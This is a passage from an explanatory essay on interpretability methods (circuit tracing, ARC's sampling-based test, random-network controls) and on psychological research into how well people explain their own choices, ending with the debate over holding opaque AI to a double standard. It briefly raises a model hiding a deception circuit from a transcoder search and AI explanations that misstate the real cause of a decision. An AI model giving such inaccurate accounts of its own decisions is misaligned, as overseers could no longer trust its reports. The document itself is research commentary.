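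The method also revealed signs of planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyme for a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing those features there changed the last word of that line, while changing them at other points had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

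They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this.

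Work in 2026 has mostly applied the method to more kinds of models and made it easier to use:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles both pictures and text.
- *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to study how image models represent abstract concepts.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder circuits to study planning in language models.
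- *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing the graphs.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that generate images, and its results give some idea of how precise the graphs are. The researchers tried to correct a colour bias by changing features. In one model, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the bias better than changing features that were merely active at the same time. It also ruined the pictured object less often, though still about a third of the time.

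The computation required is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they consider the method intractable for the largest models.

### Removing, swapping and predicting

The tests in these two studies are examples of more general ones. Removing parts can show whether a circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it. Removing everything else can show whether the circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it can produce the behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues score these as

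- necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly. If it answers 18% correctly without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. If the circuit alone answers 63% correctly, its sufficiency is 63/90 = 0.7.

A circuit can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a model can get from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut, disabling either route may leave the answer unchanged, so each would look unnecessary even though the model uses both. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. The scores also depend on whether researchers "remove" a part by setting it to zero, to its average value or to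 its value on some other input.

Swapping activations between inputs is a more specific test, because the explanation has to predict the effect of each swap. If a network adds modulo 7 by the wave method, it should represent 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 the same way after step 2, since both leave a remainder of 2. Copying the activations at that point from one run to the other should leave the answer unchanged, while copying them from 1 + 3 into a run on 5 + 4 should change the answer from 2 to 4. An explanation that is wrong about which values the network computes, or where, will usually fail one of these tests.

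Researchers should also test an explanation on cases they did not use to develop it. Barez and colleagues complain that studies often report hand-picked examples and omit failures. They suggest measuring the share of inputs on which a circuit has a meaningful effect, and checking that the effect persists when the prompt is reworded or the analysis is repeated with different random settings. A circuit that handles "the capital of the state containing Dallas" but plays no part in "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" would explain much less than its label would lead readers to expect.

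### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation passes if it helps a computer estimate a network's behaviour at least as well as running the network many times would.

Suppose someone wants to know a network's average output. The obvious method is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean, which has an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every network there is an explanation, not much longer than the network's own list of parameters, from which an algorithm can make an estimate that

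- takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than N runs of the network,
- has an average squared error of at most V/N, and
- is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

An explanation could pass simply by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC's full version splits the input in two and requires good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen values of one part. The explanation would have to work for a range of questions, so it could not just list the answers.

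ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates it with an example. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect any output except 0, yet the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count only those 100 inputs as exceptions and put the average close to 0, because the explanation gives no reason to expect 1 on any others. If the network does always output 1, a good explanation must include the reason why.

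Explanations could help most with rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and nobody could run a network often enough to observe it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

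ARC expects the explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the idea as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But an explanation that nobody can read wouldn't make a network more interpretable in the ordinary sense. It would be more like a good measuring instrument, which could still be valuable to someone who mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

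So far the approach works on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. ARC's algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind this result, gives good guarantees for the method only before training begins. Training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm doesn't track.

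In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

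### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also use random networks to test whether a method produces false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance.

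*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats this kind of mistake, using the language model BERT with its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns of activation that matched whether a review was positive. They found many, because about one in twenty meaningless patterns will pass a test with a 5% threshold. A standard statistical correction removes this problem.

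A harder problem arises with *probes*, the simple formulas that researchers use to read properties off activations. A probe could tell positive from negative reviews in the random network better than chance. The information may really be present, because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing the difference between "wonderful" and "terrible". But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

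In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models and on copies with random weights. An AI model described each sampled feature, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

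The features did differ in how abstract they were. In the random copies, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented ideas instead of particular words. So the result shows that a high score for readable labels is poor evidence that a method has found something the network learned, but not that autoencoder features are meaningless.

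Interventions don't fully solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which intervention-based methods also produced explanations of random networks. The risk is greatest when researchers can search a huge number of possible explanations for one that passes. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by labelling and grouping their features before they measured the effects of changing them.

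*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on both the trained network and a randomised copy, and treating a finding as evidence of learning only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one. For probes, this check eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects look much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block of the network, or compare the network with a version saved partway through training. These checks take little compute, and brain researchers can't do anything similar, but the paper calls them "a low bar". They can't show which of several explanations is right when all of them fit the trained network.

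### The state of the field in late 2026

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues credit the field with substantial progress in extracting features that people can interpret, finding circuits for particular tasks and changing models' behaviour in targeted ways. But they say that current methods leave many behaviours only partly explained, often fail on unfamiliar kinds of input and are hard to apply to the largest models. They add that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

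The survey describes better evaluation as one of the field's most pressing problems. Researchers currently judge autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations, and circuits by how much behaviour they recover, so it's hard to tell which method explains more. The survey proposes judging all methods on whether they identify the right causes, how much they leave out, how stable their results are, whether the parts they identify are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanations. Researchers have not yet turned these criteria into shared tests.

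Barez and colleagues consider even an explanation that passes every available test to be only the best one so far. Explanations for group operations, for example, have been revised repeatedly. They are especially cautious about negative results from replacement models. If researchers search a transcoder for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original model might still contain one that the transcoder failed to copy. They therefore want reports to state exactly which parts the researchers searched, and not to conclude that no such circuit exists.

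## How well people explain their own choices

If a driver says he takes the ring road because it is quicker, a listener can't tell from that alone whether he really takes it out of habit. So psychologists test people's explanations by changing one possible cause of a choice, measuring how much this changes what people choose, and asking them what influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their own choices badly because they have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind them. People who have just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it. But if a friend asks why they enjoyed a party, they may readily answer that they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this answer comes from a general theory of why people enjoy parties, plus a quick check that the person's worst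 enemies weren't there. A stranger could have guessed the same answer, although it may well be true.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, interviewers who claimed to be doing a consumer survey showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with smells.

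In other experiments, people overlooked real influences or reported influences that had no measurable effect:

| What the researchers did | Measured effect | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" before naming a detergent | Expected answers, such as "Tide", rose from 10% to 20% on average | Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs unprompted |
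| Gave 152 students a scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib | None on the scene's emotional impact | 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact |
| Ran a power saw outside while students watched a film | None on their ratings of the film | 55% said the noise had lowered at least one rating |
| Showed the same film out of focus | None on their ratings | 27% said the poor focus had lowered at least one rating |

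Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations largely because they expected people to explain their choices wrongly, so we can't infer from the results how often people are wrong in daily life. They also admit that they were no better than the participants at predicting which influences would matter.

Some of the explanations may also have been partly right. If the word pairs doubled the share of people who gave the expected answer, about half of those people would have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" could be the true reason.

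Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the interviewers in the stocking experiment may have asked about the wrong cause. People may have examined the stockings from left to right and followed a rule such as "if the next pair is as good as the last, take the next one". With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the pair on the far right. Position would then predict the choice even though people weren't responding to it, so they could reasonably deny that it mattered.

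If people were following this rule, we still need to explain why they said that the pair they chose was better. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article, a philosopher suggests that the experiment practically invited confabulation. The stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be wrong. The philosopher compares this to judging people's colour vision in low light. That seems a fair objection to generalising from the experiment. Still, the participants didn't notice that they had no good reason for their preference, as people with good access to their own reasons should have.

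*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the same experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might accurately report comparing the pairs and settling on the last one without knowing why the comparison favoured the right-hand side. The argument therefore supports introspection about how people decide, but gives less support to asking "why did you choose that?" to learn the cause.

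### Comparing people with observers

If people explain their choices with general theories, then observers who know the same theories should explain those choices equally well. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this by asking women to read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five things:

- whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive,
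- whether it gave her excellent academic credentials,
- whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk,
- whether she had been in a serious car accident, and
- whether the reader expected to meet her.

The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then estimated how much each of the five things had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions instead, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person. The researchers calculated the real effects by comparing the ratings of readers who saw different versions of the file.

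The table shows correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

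Readers described the influences on their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups did badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports must be more accurate than observers' to show *privileged access*, which means knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

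This is a sensible test, but a tie doesn't prove that both groups reached their answers the same way. Suppose a woman dislikes a man because he shouted at her. She may know the reason directly, while a friend who heard about the shouting can guess it. The problem is extreme for the judgement of intelligence, because the observers did so well that the readers could hardly have done better.

When explaining how much they liked the applicant, the readers named much the same influences as the observers, and both groups were wrong. These shared mistakes are stronger evidence against introspection, because readers who were consulting their own minds would be unlikely to make the same errors as people who had never seen the file.

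However, each correlation comes from only five influences, so the readers' apparent inaccuracy is very uncertain. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.14 based on five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so the researchers could estimate the coffee's average effect on the group but not its effect on any particular reader. A reader who correctly reported an unusual reaction would therefore have looked mistaken.

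In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that several of the studies behind Nisbett and Wilson's position used inappropriate statistical tests. Their reanalysis of the job-applicant study found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. They thought it would be more productive to ask when people have access than whether they have it.

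Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also reject the comparison with observers as confounded. They add that the experiments suffer from *demand characteristics*, cues from which participants can infer what a researcher expects. For example, the experimenter in the film study apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking whether they had affected the ratings. Some participants may have said yes because they inferred from the apology that this was the expected answer. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility.

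### Defending a choice one did not make

Those experiments could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but seldom that a particular person's explanation was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed the person a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one.

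After excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, the researchers analysed 354 swaps. People noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. Interviews afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. This count was generous because the researchers told people about the trick, let them sort through the photographs and gave credit for picking out a swapped one even if they also picked some that were never swapped. People noticed no more swaps when the two faces looked less alike, but they noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose.

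Johansson and colleagues called this effect *choice blindness*. They also described the experiment as a hypothetical to people who had missed every swap, and 84% of them thought they would notice such a trick.

Some people justified their supposed choice with features that only the new face had. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the woman in the new photograph for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face. Independent raters found that explanations of swapped choices were just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones, so a listener can't use any of these qualities to tell which explanations are true.

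These results don't show that people also make up their explanations of ordinary choices, though Johansson and colleagues mention that as a radical reading. True and false explanations can sound alike, and nobody knows how many explanations of the unswapped choices were accurate. Some people may also have come to prefer the new face once they were holding it. If so, "because she has dark hair" could accurately explain their current preference even though it's false as an account of their earlier choice.

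The effect occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before people tried their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

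People who trust an experimenter have little reason to check what they receive. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. In a Lund University thesis, however, Vogel reports that people still miss false feedback about their choices when researchers have told them to watch for it. People also miss swaps when they look at the pictures. In an earlier version of the face experiment, eye tracking confirmed that the 18 participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, and they detected 37% of the swaps.

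### Asking better questions

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues suspected that people miss swaps because nobody has helped them recall the moment of choice. They repeated the face experiment with 30 management and engineering students, who could take as long as they liked to choose. Each student was meant to face three swaps. In two, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. In the other, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over.

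During these interviews, the experimenter asked the student to picture the two photographs again and describe step by step what had happened. For example, the experimenter might ask which part of the right-hand face the student had looked at first, and what came next. The experimenter never asked "why" and avoided suggesting anything about the faces.

The students detected 20 of 25 swaps after an interview (80%) and 16 of 48 without one (33%). These totals include some doubtful cases, in which students picked out a swapped photograph only after hearing about the trick. Counting only the students who noticed immediately, or who clearly identified the photograph without help, gives 17 of 25 (68%) with an interview and 9 of 48 (19%) without. Students did better after an interview even though it delayed their second look at the photograph by at least 15 minutes, which should have made the swap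 harder to notice. They also hadn't studied those faces harder in advance, since they didn't know which choices would lead to an interview.

One weakness is that the interviewer also performed the card trick and so knew about the swap. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but a transcript can't capture everything an interviewer might convey. A long interview about a single photograph could also make a student suspect that something was unusual about it.

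More importantly, a student could detect a swap by remembering the face they chose, without knowing why they preferred it. The students described in rich detail how they had chosen. Some imagined saying hello to each woman, while others compared the two faces as if laying one over the other on tracing paper. Petitmengin and colleagues think the high detection rate strongly supports these descriptions. It does suggest that the students were drawing on real memories of the moment, but someone can remember two faces perfectly and still be wrong about why they chose one. Recording eye movements, as Petitmengin and colleagues suggest, could test the descriptions by showing whether a student who remembers looking at the left-hand picture first really did so.

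### Split-brain patients and the feeling of understanding

The clearest cases of confabulation come from a few patients with severe epilepsy. To control their seizures, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives what appears on the right side of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives what appears on the left side.

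In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to choose related pictures from a set, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

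Here the researchers knew the real cause and knew that the speaking half of the brain had no access to it, so the case is a very convincing example of confabulation. It is a poor guide to how common confabulation is, because there are few such patients and years of epilepsy may have changed their brains before the surgery. In people whose brain halves are connected, the part that produces speech usually has access to what the other half has seen. The case of P.S. shows that someone can invent a cause fluently, without any sense of guessing, when the real one is unavailable, but it doesn't show how often the real cause is unavailable to other people.

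People can also fail to notice that they are guessing when they think they understand how something works. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

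Ratings did not fall in the same way when people described procedures they knew, such as how to cook something. This makes it less likely that the drop happened simply because difficult writing tasks make people more modest. People can easily check whether they know a recipe by running through it in their heads, but a vague picture of a zip may feel like an explanation until they try to put it into words.

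These experiments were about machines, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people explain their choices. They suggest that people's confidence in their ability to explain something is a poor guide to whether they can, and that spelling out the steps can show them what they don't know. This helps less with choices, because people can't go back and examine a decision the way they can examine a zip.

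### Thinking aloud

In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that psychologists had become too suspicious of what people say about their thoughts. They proposed that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory and they can put it into words. Reports become less reliable when people have to recall thoughts from some time ago or infer something they never attended to.

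Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two" while thinking aloud. This is good evidence that they split the problem into 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and added the results. A researcher can check it against their timing and mistakes, since a person who works this way will sometimes make errors by losing one of the two parts. But the person probably can't say how they knew that 7 × 6 is 42, because the answer came straight from memory, with no intermediate thoughts to report.

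Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend, and that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. But they argue that people mistake these results for the process that produced them. For example, an acquaintance claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

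The wording of the question also matters. People can say whatever is going through their minds without extra reasoning, but explaining why they are doing each thing requires them to work out reasons, which can change how they go about the task. The standard question in the experiments on stockings and faces, "Why did you choose that?", requires this kind of explanation after the choice is over.

Thinking aloud can't reveal a cause that never enters a person's attention. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds, but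 fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning.

Even those reports may not have come from introspection. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other tests had shown to be useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the moving cord had not. A person thinking aloud could have accurately reported the thought "I could make it swing" without knowing what had prompted it.

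### Reporting how much each attribute mattered

Researchers can now test people's accounts of their choices more precisely than Nisbett and Bellows could. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked each participant to make 100 choices, each between two options. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two studies and real films in another. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby.

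A simple model of such choices gives each option the value

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the option's score on an attribute and each w is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. Home B scores 0.5 and 1, so its value is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the person should choose A.

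Many people take shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, treating every attribute they care about as equally important, or noticing which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Shortcuts can change the choice. If the same person treated size and kitchen as equally important, B would win by 1.5 to 1.2. Morris and colleagues therefore estimated both the weights and the method that best explained each person's 100 choices, then compared these estimates with what the person reported afterwards.

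| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their whole method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People were very good at saying what had mattered to them when choosing homes, and moderately good for films. They were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes, and most got at least one part of the method wrong. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Their average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

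The researchers then ran a much stronger version of the comparison with observers. Nisbett and Bellows had given observers only a general description of each influence. Here, each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. The participants received no such bonus but still did better. Their average correlation for the weights was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

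This is good evidence that people knew something about their choices that observers could not work out from watching them. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of this knowledge, but they grant that people might instead have relied on memories of similar choices or on beliefs about their own tastes. A participant might know, for instance, that she has always hated small homes. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

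The design made the task easier than explaining many everyday choices. All nine possible influences were labelled on the screen, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also randomised the order of the attributes and the position of the homes, so the study didn't test whether people notice being swayed by something like position, and someone who described their nine weights perfectly could still deny favouring the stockings on the right.

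In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that people did much worse. Farber asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes, and to rank those attributes by importance. Only 12.9% of them gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. Picking an attribute at random would match 11% of the time.

This result may be due more to the measurements than to the people. Morris and colleagues ran simulations and concluded that they needed 100 choices per person to estimate nine weights accurately. With only 27, the attribute that seems most important may often be the wrong one, and then even a perfectly accurate report would not match it. People may also know less about their food choices, perhaps because they make them more out of habit. Repeating the food study with more choices per person would help settle this.

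### When people explain themselves well

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain themselves accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and seems like a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible candidates. For example, someone hit by a stranger will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. The choice between homes fits these conditions quite well, so the 1977 theory would predict some accuracy there. The theory is less able to explain why people did better than well-informed observers.

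Their list of conditions that make reports worse has held up well:

- **A delay before the question.** People may forget the real influence or remember one that was never there. The longer they wait, the more they have to rely on what usually causes such choices.
- **The mechanics of judging.** People rarely suspect that the order or position of things affected their opinion, because it seems absurd as a reason for liking something.
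- **Events that did not happen.** Someone may sense that a colleague dislikes them because the colleague never smiles or says hello. Asked for evidence, they are likely to mention something the colleague did instead.
- **Small causes with large effects.** People with insomnia tend to blame stress or anxiety and overlook an overheated bedroom or a cigarette before bed.

A ready-made cultural theory can make people's reports more or less accurate. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have learned explicit rules for weighing evidence, and studies have found at least some match between the weights they report and the weights they use. Nisbett and Wilson point out that such experts could have recited the rules before seeing any cases, so their accuracy isn't evidence of introspection. When the theory doesn't fit the case, people who rely on it give a wrong explanation that sounds just as reasonable.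 The insomniac's belief about stress is also hard to disprove, because a stressed person who sleeps well can always conclude that the stress was exhausting.

People's opinions of their own insight are little help in deciding whose explanations to believe. Morris and colleagues found that participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the characteristics they measured, including attention, reasoning ability and self-reported insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

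The best evidence of why someone made a choice comes from asking them soon afterwards what they were thinking, instead of asking for their reasons. Suppose a passenger wants to know why a driver takes the ring road. Just after the turning, the passenger could ask what he was thinking about as he approached it. He can probably say so if he was comparing journey times. If he says he was thinking about dinner, that is also likely to be true, and it is better evidence that he turned out of habit than anything he might say a week later about why the ring road is quicker.

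## Whether poor human self-explanation excuses opaque machines

If people often explain their own choices wrongly, it may seem unfair to demand accurate explanations from machines. The main source of this argument is Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs it in three steps:

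1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the demand is a mistake.

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, similarly told an event in Sydney that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that it "may not be the true explanation", as Peng recounts in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017). Engineers might end up doing the same with machines, training one system to find answers and another to explain them. Peng asks why anyone would keep the first system if a second, more understandable one can predict its answers. One reply is that explanation programs often imitate the original only on cases close to the one being explained, so they can't replace it.

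Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation when a program makes a decision about them, but they doubt that it should describe how the program works internally. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we can understand why without a list of her brain states. A judge's reasons for a sentence are the same kind of explanation. For programs, Zerilli and colleagues suggest saying which factors affected the decision and how much. A car insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

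Zerilli and colleagues criticize demands like the one a House of Lords committee made in 2018, that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. No judge or loan officer could give a full explanation if it had to include every hunch and first impression. Hill's conclusion is broader than theirs, because they say they are inclined to join the calls for more transparency and object only to some forms of it.

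### Whether people are equally opaque

The experiments on human self-report only partly support the claim that people are as opaque as AI. People sometimes invent reasons, but participants choosing between homes or films knew more about what had influenced them than well-informed observers did.

Zerilli and colleagues add evidence about institutions. Research on prejudicial news coverage suggests that it affects judges and jurors similarly, even when both try hard to be impartial. A common-law judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to justify it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Committees make their members justify themselves, but the justifications may not be good ones. In a classic experiment, people were more likely to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added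 "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all. (Zerilli and colleagues admit that a queue is not a public committee.)

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects that this leaves out what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will probably call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start giving experience real weight. Her explanation could then be a good guide to how she will treat later applicants, even if it was wrong about the first.

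Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended choices they had not made. When participants later saw the same pairs of faces, they kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another study, researchers misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as theirs, and the change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

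The explanation programs that Peters discusses have no such effect on the systems they explain. Suppose a system predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity is correlated with age in the records. An explanation program might report that age was decisive. That explanation would often predict the system's answers correctly, but it would be false and would stay false until a programmer noticed. A person who gave the same explanation could start deciding by age, which would make it true of their later decisions.

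This shows that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, which is all Peters claims. But it does little for the first applicant, who wants to know why the manager rejected *her*. The follow-up experiments are also weaker support than they seem, because they show that people stick to a choice but don't test whether they stick to the reason they gave for it. To test that, researchers would have to show new faces to someone who had praised dark hair and see whether that person now preferred dark-haired people.

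Peters also argues that people's reasons must be fairly reliable because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But few people see enough of a manager's decisions to notice inconsistencies.

Peters says only that explanation systems *currently* can't change the systems they explain, but also gives a reason engineers wouldn't want them to. Opaque systems are useful because they can follow patterns too complicated for a short explanation, so forcing them to follow the explanation would make them less accurate. This applies less well to a language model, in which one network produces both the answer and the explanation. Suppose the model rejects a loan application and its explanation is that the applicant's income was too low. Developers can double the income and resubmit the application. If the model still rejects it, they can train the model until its answers and explanations agree, either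 by correcting the explanations or by changing how it decides. Changing how it decides would be much like what Peters describes in people, except that the pressure would come from developers instead of colleagues. It need not make the network redundant, because an explanation that mentions income doesn't specify how the rest of the decision is made.

So the lack of self-regulation is a feature of one common design, not a permanent difference between people and machines. Experiments are needed to measure how accurate such training makes a model's explanations.

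Peters's other point is harder to answer by changing a network's training. A doctor's hunch may come from rules that she once applied consciously and that her profession had examined, even if she can no longer state them. A network usually learns its patterns from data without anyone examining them first. Peters acknowledges that people can absorb prejudices in the same way they absorb professional rules.

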